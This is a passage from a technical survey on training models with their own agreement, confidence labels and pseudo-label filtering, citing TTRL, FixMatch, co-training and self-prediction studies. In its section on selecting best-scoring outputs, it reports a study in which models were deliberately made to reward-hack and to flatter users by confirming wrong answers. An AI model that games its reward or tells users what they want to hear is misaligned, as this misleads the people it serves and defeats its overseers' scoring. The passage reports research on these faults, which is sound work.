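Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the simplest way to reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers each question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. The updated model then produces the next set of answers. Because TTRL needs no answer key, a developer can train the model on the same questions it has to answer.

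TTRL can work very well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, single answers were more accurate on average than the original vote. Neither could happen in the toy calculation, where the vote never improves and single answers can at best match it.

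The gains may not last. Shafayat et al. (2025) found that similar rewards could improve a model and then make it collapse. He et al. tracked both phases by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Then agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for change and the number of samples, but the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

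They also compared majority voting with four rewards based on how certain the model's word-by-word probabilities are. One of these, *self-certainty*, measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. Performance declined about as slowly with self-certainty as with majority voting. A reward for the total probability of a response led to very short responses, because every extra word lowers the total. Two rewards for low entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

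Using one of the entropy rewards, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) tested vote and self-certainty rewards on mathematics, science and graph problems, using 1,024 training problems. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting. Vote rewards helped only models with extra mathematical training, such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

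Those failures happened under fairly favorable conditions. Rahman and colleagues used an answer key to select training problems that the model got right between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This removed the questions the model always got wrong, including its most stable errors. A developer without an answer key would have had to leave those questions in.

The starting model also matters. Llama-3.2-3B learned from majority votes after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning, but its instruction-tuned version did not. In He and colleagues' runs, a Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

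The clearest case is a run by Wang and colleagues on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began with an accuracy of 0.8%, so nearly all its majority answers were wrong. During training, the average share of samples that gave the majority answer rose steadily toward 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy had little room to fall, so the model's increase in certainty is the more notable result. Voting helped the same model on the easier problems in MATH-500, where TTRL raised its accuracy from 50.7% to 62.3%.

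### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues argue that looking at one question at a time misses how the model learns, because each update adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to weights that every question shares. In their measurements, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little direct effect on the question it came from. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether those in the same batch push the weights in a common direction.

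They compare the update from vote rewards with the update that an answer key would have produced from the same samples:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-a)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $a$ measures how much of the useful update is lost, and this loss has mostly the same effect as taking a smaller step. The vector $E_\perp$ is the part that points in a different direction. If the errors from different questions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The useful signal has a component that many questions share, so it grows in proportion to the batch size.

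Suppose each question contributes 1 unit in a shared useful direction, and each wrong vote adds an error of 5 units. In a batch of 100 questions with 30 wrong votes, the useful signal is 100 units. If the errors point in random directions, they add up to only about 27 units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 150 units and exceed the signal. A larger batch makes random errors smaller relative to the signal, but not errors that point the same way.

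In practice the errors looked close to random. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from the vote labels pointed in the same direction as the expected update from the answer key, within the margin of error. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the answer-key rewards at random, the direction of the update did not change. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length, which makes the errors alike, reduced the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates from 1, meaning the same direction, to 0.29, where 0 would mean unrelated directions. At 31%, the length rule reduced the cosine to −0.13, so the update pointed away from the correct direction.

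This explains how training on majority votes can correct the model on questions where the majority answer is wrong. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions in the analysis. A first-order estimate suggests that the vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because of what the model learned from the other questions. Outside the training set, the majority answer was wrong at the start on 66 hard problems, and after 20 steps it was right on 13 of them. That is about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

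The comparison leaves out the most stable errors because it covers only questions on which some of the 16 sampled answers were right and some were wrong. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this left 164 of 256 questions. The method rewards each answer relative to the average for its question, so when all 16 answers are wrong, the answer key produces no gradient to compare with. If all 16 give the same wrong answer, the vote produces no gradient either, and the error can change only through what the model learns from other questions. If the wrong answers differ, the vote still rewards one of them, but the comparison doesn't include that effect.

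### How both findings can hold

The sharpening argument describes how training on a vote affects the model on that same question when nothing else intervenes, while Wilson and colleagues describe what happens when the model also trains on many other questions. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the training repeats questions, how many of the votes are right, and which questions the test uses.

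When training repeats a question, a wrong answer that keeps its majority pushes the model in much the same direction on every pass, so its effects no longer cancel. The stable phase in He and colleagues' longest run ended after about four passes through the data. Wilson and colleagues followed their run for 20 steps of 256 questions each, drawn from about 29,000, so most questions could have come up only once. Even so, there were early signs of errors building up. Over nine steps, they added up slightly faster than randomly directed errors would have, though much more slowly than the useful signal.

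A batch also needs enough correct votes to give training a useful common direction. On AIME25, Wang and colleagues' model had almost none. Rahman and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing correct answers in the training set with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which resembles the labels that stable errors produce. Qwen models on mathematics and science still improved with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse with 50% corrupted. A model's earlier training seems to affect how many wrong labels it can tolerate.

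The choice of test questions may explain another apparent conflict. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. The votes soon became unanimous and wrong on every problem, yet accuracy rose on two other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained on 30 problems where nearly all the votes were wrong, and accuracy on those same problems fell to zero. In both experiments the model settled on wrong answers to its training questions, but only He and colleagues tested whether it had improved elsewhere.

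He et al. suggest that small training sets are safer because they change the model less. Their runs with 32 problems never collapsed within 600 steps, while those with 512 always did. But the AIME25 result shows that training on a small set can still damage the model's answers to the questions in that set. A developer who wants better mathematics in general may accept wrong answers to 32 training problems, but those errors matter much more if users will ask the same questions.

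Even where training on votes helped, training on an answer key helped more. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with the key. In an earlier comparison, doubling the batch size didn't close the gap. Wilson and colleagues expect vote training to do worst where models share a widespread misconception, because the votes would then be wrong in the same way on many questions.

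### What the vote experiments imply for confidence labels

These experiments reward models for their answers and don't train them to report confidence, so they can't directly test whether stated confidence gets better or worse. They still show how the agreement labels would change, because the average vote reward is the average share of samples that match the majority.

Wilson and colleagues found that the difference between that average and the accuracy of the samples grew from 0.09 to 0.15 during vote training but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 during training with the answer key. In the toy calculation, the same difference also grew, from 0.08 to 0.13 in the first round. So the labels became more overconfident within 20 steps, even though the model was getting more accurate and its updates pointed in nearly the right direction.

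In the AIME25 run, the labels ended close to 100% on answers that were all wrong. Agreement became a better guide to correctness under RLMF, but RLMF used an answer key, so that result doesn't show that feedback is safe when all the labels come from the model.

A method can be good enough for improving answers and still produce poor confidence targets. A wrong vote on one question may do little harm to the next update, because errors can partly cancel in the weights. But a developer who computes a confidence label for that question still gets a high number for a wrong answer.

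Confidence labels computed before any vote training would be based on agreement while it is still informative, but they would describe how the model used to answer. Old votes also work less well as rewards. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current one, yet produced much less of the useful update.

### Labels that describe an earlier model

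Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested fixed-label training on predictions of behavior instead of confidence. They fine-tuned four models on records of how each had answered yes-or-no questions about its own behavior. In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many times out of 100 it would answer yes. The target was the rate they had measured before training.

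They then tested the models on 40 question categories held out of training. The test used the *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when that requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". Most models endorse similar behaviors, but this gap varies a lot between models, so predicting it requires some knowledge of the particular model. The first three numeric columns show correlations between predicted and measured gaps.

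| Model | Before training: prediction vs. own behavior | After training: prediction vs. new behavior | After training: prediction vs. old behavior | Drift in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behavior, but training also changed that behavior. The more it changed, the more the predictions' scores against the old and new behavior differed. Gemma and DeepSeek hardly changed, so their predictions scored almost the same against both. Qwen's predictions fitted its old behavior better, as one would expect from out-of-date labels. Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama's predictions also partly describe its old behavior, but their figures show a better fit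 with its new behavior. Llama therefore shows that training can change behavior a lot, but it isn't good evidence that the predictions still describe the old behavior.

Some of the apparent progress came from the models behaving more like other models. On a test of discrimination in decisions about people, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41 after training. But a prediction based only on how other models behave also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more similar to them. Confidence training could have the same effect: if it makes a model's answers more uniform, the model's confidence becomes easier to predict even if the model has learned nothing about itself.

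The gains didn't carry over to other kinds of behavior. Blandfort and Pawar also tested the models on separate evaluations, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The average correlation between self-report and behavior rose by no more than 0.04 for any of the four models. Across nine evaluations and twelve untrained models, a model's description of its own behavior had an average correlation of 0.04 with what it did. When models were instead asked what AI assistants in general would do, their answers had an average correlation of 0.16 with their own behavior.

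This seems to conflict with 2024 work by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses and took the results as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that others lack. Blandfort and Pawar repeated that kind of training with 30,000 examples, such as asking the model what the second word of its response would be. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new categories rose from 46% to 74%. But its ability to describe its behavior across many situations barely changed, with a correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after, so predicting one response and knowing a general tendency seem to be separate skills.

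*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) also found that models can predict their own individual responses. Without any training in self-prediction, the tested models generally predicted their own outputs better than other models did. The tasks included naming a particular word of a coming response and predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma. Because these tasks involve single responses, the finding doesn't contradict the poor results on general tendencies.

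Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues bears on whether a model's reports keep up when its answers change. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. Without further training, it became better at naming those words when asked what it would say. This might mean changes in a model's answers carry over to its reports. But the model could also have produced the assigned word just because the new prompt contained the original question, which would require no knowledge of its own behavior.

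Confidence in a single answer is probably closer to Binder's task than to a general tendency. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that information about a coming response is already present while the model processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to a report, whereas a rate across many situations isn't represented at any one moment, so the model has to memorize it. This fits EliCal's results, where confidence training carried over to datasets the model hadn't seen. If the hypothesis is correct, a model trained to report confidence on individual questions may still be unable to report how often it gets chemistry questions wrong.

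A developer can measure drift without an answer key by sampling the model again after training and comparing the agreement among its new answers to the old labels. If agreement has changed, recomputing the labels brings them up to date. When training doesn't reward agreement, repeated relabeling could stabilize once each round changes the answers very little. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so they didn't test this. Even then, the model's reported confidence would accurately reflect the agreement among its current answers, including answers that are wrong every time.

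## Does keeping only selected labels break the loop?

If some self-computed labels are wrong, a developer can try to train only on the correct ones. Image classification researchers did this by discarding every pseudo-label below a confidence cutoff. This removes many wrong labels and often improves accuracy a great deal, but the wrong labels that remain are those with the highest confidence. A developer who filters confidence labels the same way also discards the examples that would train the model to express low confidence.

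### Fixed and adaptive cutoffs

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, gave the cutoff its best-known form. The network first looks at a lightly altered copy of an unlabeled image, flipped or shifted a little. If it gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes a hard pseudo-label, and the network trains to predict it on a heavily distorted copy of the same image. If no class reaches 0.95, the image adds nothing to the loss:

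$$L_u = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\max_k q_k \ge 0.95\bigr]\;\ell\bigl(\hat q,\, f_{\text{distorted}}\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the prediction on the light copy, $\hat q$ its top class, and $f_{\text{distorted}}$ the prediction on the distorted copy. Few predictions reach 0.95 early in training, so the true labels dominate at first without a schedule like Lee's.

FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labeled images and 88.61% with 40. Sohn and colleagues also varied the cutoff on one set of 250 labels and measured the pseudo-labels at the end of training.

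| Cutoff | Unlabeled images above it | Wrong labels among those | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.95 nearly halved the share of wrong labels and lowered the test error by 1.6 points. At a cutoff of 0.99, about 2% of the labels were still wrong, at least twice the share expected from a calibrated network at that confidence.

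The cutoff is only part of why FixMatch works. When Sohn and colleagues trained on lightly altered copies of the images instead of distorted ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The starting labels matter too. With one labeled image per class, median accuracy was 78% when those ten images were typical of their classes, but accuracy was 10% when they were outliers.

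A fixed cutoff is hard on difficult classes, because the network rarely reaches 95% confidence on them and so rarely trains on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own cutoff. Let $n(c)$ be the number of unlabeled images that the network has assigned to class $c$ with more than 95% confidence. The cutoff is

$$T(c) = \frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}\times 0.95, \qquad \beta(c) = \frac{n(c)}{\max_{c'} n(c')}.$$

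The class with the most confident predictions keeps the cutoff of 0.95, and a class with half as many gets 0.32. Zhang and colleagues write that each cutoff would ideally depend on the measured accuracy of the class, but they decided against this because it would use up scarce labels and slow the training. They use the count of confident predictions instead, so the cutoffs have no outside check.

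In *FreeMatch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed 0.95 with an overall cutoff that is a running average of the network's own top probabilities. It starts at one divided by the number of classes and rises as the network becomes more certain. A second running average lowers the cutoff for classes the network predicts less often. The table gives their error rates for all three methods, using the best version saved during each run.

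| Dataset and number of labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 24.79% | 13.85% | 8.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86% | 4.98% | 4.88% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% | 37.98% |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.97% | 29.15% | 15.56% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% | 1.97% |

Adaptive cutoffs helped most when labels were very scarce, and hardly at all on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. On SVHN, FlexMatch's error was more than double FixMatch's. Zhang and colleagues think this is because some digits are more common than others. A digit with half as many images as the most common one can never have as many confident predictions, so its cutoff stays near 0.32 even after the network has learned it well, and wrong labels keep getting into training. FreeMatch avoided this on SVHN partly because its developers held the cutoff between 0.9 and 0.95, which made it almost fixed.

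FreeMatch's cutoff also can't detect general overconfidence. If the network's confidence rises on all its predictions, right or wrong, the average rises too and mostly the same images pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit, writing that the adaptiveness still comes from the model's own predictions.

### Soft weights and a second test

A cutoff treats a label at 0.951 as fully reliable and one at 0.949 as worthless. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replaced the step with a slope. Labels at or above the network's average confidence $\mu$ get full weight. Below the average, the weight is

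$$\lambda(s) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the confidence in the label and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of confidence over recent batches. If the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.1, a label with 70% confidence counts for 0.61 of a full one and a label with 60% confidence for 0.14.

Chen and colleagues use the two-moons dataset, with four labeled points, to illustrate the problem. FixMatch's cutoff excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch kept more of them, but about 16% of the labels it used were wrong. SoftMatch used almost all the points and had the lowest error of the three, though a toy dataset with clean clusters favors any method that relies on the network's grouping.

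In *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021) blamed the poor record of pseudo-labeling on badly calibrated networks, whose wrong predictions can pass a confidence cutoff. They added a second test, in which the network classifies each image ten times with dropout switched on, which makes its predictions vary. They keep a label if its confidence is at least 0.7 and the standard deviation over the ten runs is at most 0.05.

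An image that fails selection can still get a negative label. If the network is consistently sure that the image is *not* a truck, training lowers the probability of truck without raising that of any particular class. After each round, Rizve and colleagues discard the trained network and start a new one, which limits how far an error can carry over. The table shows what each part contributed on CIFAR-10.

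| Training | Error, 1,000 labels | Error, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 27.66% | 16.65% |
| All pseudo-labels | 22.60% | 12.94% |
| Confidence cutoff | 16.50% | 10.02% |
| Confidence cutoff, better-calibrated network | 13.68% | 8.09% |
| Confidence cutoff and dropout test | 9.46% | 6.64% |
| The same, with negative labels | 8.14% | 6.36% |

Selection made the pseudo-labels more accurate here. In the first round with 1,000 labels, 72% of all pseudo-labels were right, compared with 77% of those that passed the confidence cutoff and 95% of those that passed both tests. Only 20,217 of 49,000 images passed both.

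The later rounds are less reassuring. By the tenth, the method kept 93% of the labels, and 90.29% of those were right. That left roughly 4,400 wrong labels in the training set, up from about 1,000 in the first round. The network was now producing thousands of wrong labels with enough confidence and consistency to pass both tests. Low spread across dropout runs is similar to high agreement among a language model's samples, and an error that a model repeats consistently will pass either test.

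### The assumption behind every cutoff

All these methods assume that labels with higher confidence are wrong less often. Chen and colleagues state this assumption, and FreeMatch's developers justify their cutoff by appealing to "a well-calibrated model". If a miscalibrated model's confidence is always too high but still ranks the labels correctly, a higher cutoff would work. But if wrong labels are among the most confident, no cutoff removes them.

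Trained classifiers can be far from the ideal. Rahman and colleagues found that many of FlexMatch's most confident predictions were wrong, as with FixMatch. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes the theoretical case for cutoffs as heuristic, though they work in practice. It derives the exact bias that a cutoff introduces when a researcher later uses the selected labels in a regression.

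Recent methods try to make confidence scores more accurate or to select labels using more than confidence. *CaliMatch* calibrates the classifier during training and adds a second cutoff to reject images that belong to none of the classes. *CoVar* (2026) considers both confidence and how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes. A plain confidence cutoff treats a prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog the same as one of 60% cat and 10% for each of four other classes, although only the first has a strong alternative to cat. Considering the distribution should help most with moderately confident labels, because when a network gives the wrong class 99%, only 1% remains to examine.

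### Filtering confidence labels removes the doubt

A classifier that skips a blurry picture of a cat can still learn about cats from clearer ones. But in confidence training, the label is itself a level of confidence, so if a developer drops the questions on which a model's answers disagree, the training set no longer contains any examples of low confidence.

The earlier derivation showed that a perfectly trained model states the expected label for each question. After filtering, it states the expected label among the examples that the developer kept:

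$$f^*(q) = \mathbb{E}[\,c \mid q,\ \text{kept}\,].$$

Suppose a model gives its main answer to a question 70% of the time. The developer computes each confidence label from ten samples and keeps only labels of 80% or more. About 38% of the labels for such a question pass, and those average 85%. The filter therefore raises the labeled confidence by 15 points even though the model's answers haven't changed. Labels for questions with much lower agreement almost never pass, so the model has to generalize to those questions from a training set of high labels.

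The model from the earlier example answers 60 questions correctly on every sample, makes 25 stable errors with 90% agreement, and gives scattered answers to 15 questions with 40% agreement. The last column assumes that the trained model can't distinguish between the questions and states the average label every time.

| Agreement needed to keep a question | Questions kept | Wrong main answers among them | Average label | ECE on all 100 |
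|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 34% | 88.5% | 0.225 |
| 80% | 85 | 29% | 97% | 0.31 |
| 95% | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0.34 |

A stricter filter improves the answers in the training set but worsens the model's calibration. The strictest filter selects only correct answers, and the model learns to assign 100% confidence to everything. Both filters leave the model worse calibrated than before training, when it assigned 95% confidence every time and had an ECE of 0.29.

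### A filter that kept only right answers

Cacioli ran into this problem in an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli set the confidence label by how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all. The paper calls these labels "self-consistency" targets, but they are graded labels because the answers were checked against an answer key. Each training example contained the model's most common answer followed by the label.

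Before collecting any test results, Cacioli registered a plan to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. The filter kept 1,107 of the 2,000 questions. When training on these failed, Cacioli repeated it on all 2,000. The table gives results on 1,000 other trivia questions.

| | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
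| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Answers stated with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The distribution of labels explains the failure. The model got 963 of the 2,000 questions right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times. The filter removed all 729, and at least 87% of the remaining labels had the value 95%. A model can fit such labels very well by outputting 95% for every question.

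Wrong labels can't be the cause, because the filter used an answer key and kept only correct answers. A developer without a key would have to filter by agreement, which drops doubtful questions and also keeps errors the model makes consistently. A similar filter may explain why Xu and colleagues' model drifted toward uniform confidence, though they didn't test this. EliCal kept every question, however low its confidence label.

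The filter didn't preserve accuracy either. Accuracy fell by about the same amount with and without it, so something else in the training probably caused the drop.

Without the filter, the model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, but only into two groups. It stated 5% confidence on 494 questions and got 22.3% of them right, and it stated 95% on 498 questions and got 77.1% of them right. Average confidence therefore almost equaled accuracy, even though each stated figure was off by 17 or 18 points. This is a large improvement on a model that was nearly always sure and right 57% of the time, but someone who took "95%" at face value would see more than four times as many errors as expected.

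Cacioli also trained a control on the same answers with the labels shuffled among the questions. It fitted its training data about as well as the real version did, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501, about chance. So the improvement depended on which question had which label, and learning to use both numbers was not enough. AUROC is the more demanding test here, because ECE improved in Jang and colleagues' random-label control even though the labels were meaningless.

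The paper compares the trained model's 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample score. The second figure is weak evidence about agreement, because the score counts right answers and so predicts them almost by construction. A more informative comparison is with a linear probe on the untrained model's last layer, which reached 0.805. Before training, Gemma's internal state held at least as much information about its errors as the trained model expressed in words.

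On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was not in the training data, the unfiltered version's AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, and its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Such a large accuracy gain from confidence training is hard to take at face value. The answer format also changed, and Cacioli could read an answer from only 66 of the shuffled control's 498 responses, so the control is a weak comparison.

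Cacioli preregistered the run with the filter, which failed, but designed the successful run without it after seeing that failure, so the second result is exploratory. Both results come from one small model, trained once per condition. The explanation is still convincing, because removing the filter was the only change and the filtered labels had so little variety that a constant answer would fit most of them.

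### Selecting the best-scoring output

A developer can also sample several outputs for the same question and train on the one with the highest score. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Africa and Mani (2026) investigated when this makes a model's faults worse. They deliberately gave each of 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, one of four faults, then tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself.

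Their main theoretical result covers methods that select by score. Let $S$ be the score of an output, such as the average log-probability of its words, and let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{output has the fault} \mid S = s).$$

If we draw $k$ outputs to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that it has the fault is $\mathbb{E}[\eta(\max_i S_i)]$, compared with $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S)]$ for a single draw. The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single random score, so selection amplifies the fault if $\eta$ rises with the score, and a larger $k$ never reduces the effect. Selection suppresses the fault if $\eta$ falls with the score, and leaves its probability unchanged if $\eta$ is flat.

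Suppose the fault is a wrong answer. Half of a model's answers to a question get a high score and half get a low one, and 60% of the high-scoring answers are wrong, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A randomly chosen answer is wrong 50% of the time. The best-scoring of four answers is wrong 59% of the time, because at least one of the four nearly always has a high score. If the two error rates were swapped, the best-scoring answer would be wrong 41% of the time.

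In five of the seven methods, each faulty model generated new outputs and was trained on them. The other two methods trained the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its words or its internal activations. Each model was then tested again for its fault. The table pools the results from all seven methods.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased |
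|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad bad behavior after narrow training, such as on risky financial advice) | 72% of 160 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% of 175 |
| Spurious correlations (relying on irrelevant cues) | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | 25% of 174 |

Training the models to agree with themselves made them less likely to hack rewards and more likely to be sycophantic. Africa and Mani suggest that this is because sycophancy is the more stable fault. On the same prompts, the outputs of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Reward hacking took many forms, but the sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, which makes sycophancy the behavioral equivalent of a stable error.

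The sycophantic models' training also resembles Cacioli's filter. They were trained to check users' arithmetic, but the user was right in every example, and the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Neither training set contained examples where the model should have withheld approval.

Selection by score explained little of the drop in reward hacking. The $\eta$ curves were mostly flat, varying by less than 10 points. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, drawing a single output reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among up to 16. A control that trained models on one output per prompt, without scoring or selection, reduced it by 7.1 points on average. Africa and Mani conclude that the labeling process matters more than the choice among candidates, because it produces outputs that differ in style and content from those the model would otherwise generate.

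The control result was different for sycophancy, which fell by 0.7 points without selection but rose by 4.2 when the model picked its most probable output and by 7.8 when it revised its own draft. The paper attributes the rise to selection and scoring. This explanation may be too narrow, because revising a draft doesn't involve choosing among candidates, and the method that matched internal activations raised sycophancy by 18.8 points without scoring anything. These methods all train a sycophantic model toward its own preferred behavior.

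The faults were artificial, and language models judged many of the outputs. Sycophancy rose mainly in base models. The average rise was 19.8 points in Llama base models, but there was almost no change in versions already tuned to follow instructions. The study didn't train models to report confidence, so its percentages don't carry over to confidence training. The proposition still applies because it doesn't assume a particular kind of fault.

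### When selection helps

The proposition applies to confidence labels if the fault is a wrong answer and $S$ is the label or whatever other score the filter uses. Filtering chooses among questions instead of among outputs to one prompt, but the same argument holds because a cutoff shifts the scores upward, so the share of errors falls if $\eta$ falls as the score rises. To test that condition, a developer can grade a sample of answers, group them by score, and check whether the error rate drops from each group to the next higher one.

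No cutoff can bring the error rate below that of the top group. Ding found that 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to graduate-level science questions were wrong, so a filter that required 80% agreement on those questions would produce a training set with nearly half its answers wrong. The filter would be a poor one even if accuracy rose with agreement.

A developer who wants better answers has good reason to select labels if the error rate falls as confidence rises and is low among the most confident labels. Both were true in Rizve and colleagues' first round, when 95% of the selected labels were right. The share of wrong labels nearly doubled by their tenth round, so the check is worth repeating in later rounds.

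For confidence training, the developer also has to compare the labels before and after filtering. If the low labels have disappeared, the filter will do harm even when the curve looks perfect, as it did for Cacioli. It is safer to filter by the question or the quality of the measurement, regardless of how high the label is. Dropping questions that are too ambiguous to have one answer doesn't change the expected label for the remaining questions. Drawing more samples for a noisy label doesn't change its expected value either, and it keeps the question but takes more compute.

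Stable errors have very misleading agreement labels, but when an answer key is available to identify them, relabeling them is better than deleting them. Deletion leaves the model with no guidance on similar questions, whereas training on a low graded label teaches it that a firm answer can be wrong. In Cacioli's data, the 729 questions that the model never got right supplied most of the low labels, and the model learned to report 5% confidence only when those questions stayed in the training data.

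## Does a second model or a second view break the loop?

A confidence cutoff can't remove a model's most confident mistakes, because the score it relies on comes from the same model. A second model, or a second way of looking at the same question, could catch some of them. Researchers have trained classifiers on each other's labels since the 1990s, and the method works only if the two sources tend not to make the same mistakes.

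### Two views of a web page

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two simple classifiers to find course home pages among 1,051 pages from university computer science departments. One classifier used the words on the page and the other used the words in links that point to it, which are two *views* of the same page. Both started with 12 labeled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled the four pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set.

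| Classifier | Error with 12 labels only | Error after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Blum and Mitchell proved that co-training can turn a weak starting classifier into a very accurate one without further labels. The proof requires that the target can be learned from randomly mislabeled examples, and that the two views $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent once we know the true class $y$:

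$$P(x_1 \mid x_2, y) = P(x_1 \mid y).$$

Suppose the page classifier misses 30% of course pages, and its misses are unrelated to the words in the links. Then about 70% of course pages get the right label, whatever phrase their links contain. For the link classifier, the mistakes are random noise that averages out over many examples. But if every miss falls on a page whose links contain "lecture notes", the link classifier learns that "lecture notes" means the page isn't a course page, and more examples reinforce the error.

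Blum and Mitchell thought independence was somewhat plausible here, because different people write a page and the links to it. They added that their theorem gives a reason to doubt independence, because assuming it makes learning so easy. Two views inside one network are even less likely to be independent. Debiased Self-Training reports that accuracy hardly improved when two output heads labeled images for each other.

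### Two networks choosing examples for each other

Later methods used two networks to cope with datasets with many wrong labels. In *Co-teaching* (2018), Han, Yao and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points. From every batch, each network picks the examples whose given labels best fit its predictions, and the other network trains on them. This works because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize odd labels. When half the labels in CIFAR-10 were randomly wrong, ordinary training reached about 49% accuracy and Co-teaching reached about 74%.

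*DivideMix* (2020), by Li, Socher and Hoi, keeps examples that seem mislabeled but replaces their labels with the average of two networks' predictions. Each network sorts the data into probably clean and probably mislabeled examples for the other to use. With 80% of CIFAR-10's labels randomized, DivideMix reached about 93% accuracy, compared with 63% for ordinary training at its best point.

Those results don't carry over well to self-computed labels. Random wrong labels usually conflict with what a network predicts, which is how both methods find them. When a network makes the same error consistently, its wrong label matches its prediction, so both methods treat the label as clean. Yu, Han and colleagues also reported in 2019 that Co-teaching's two networks gradually converge, so that each ends up selecting examples for a near copy of itself. To counter this, they trained only on examples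 where the two networks disagree.

### What a second opinion is worth

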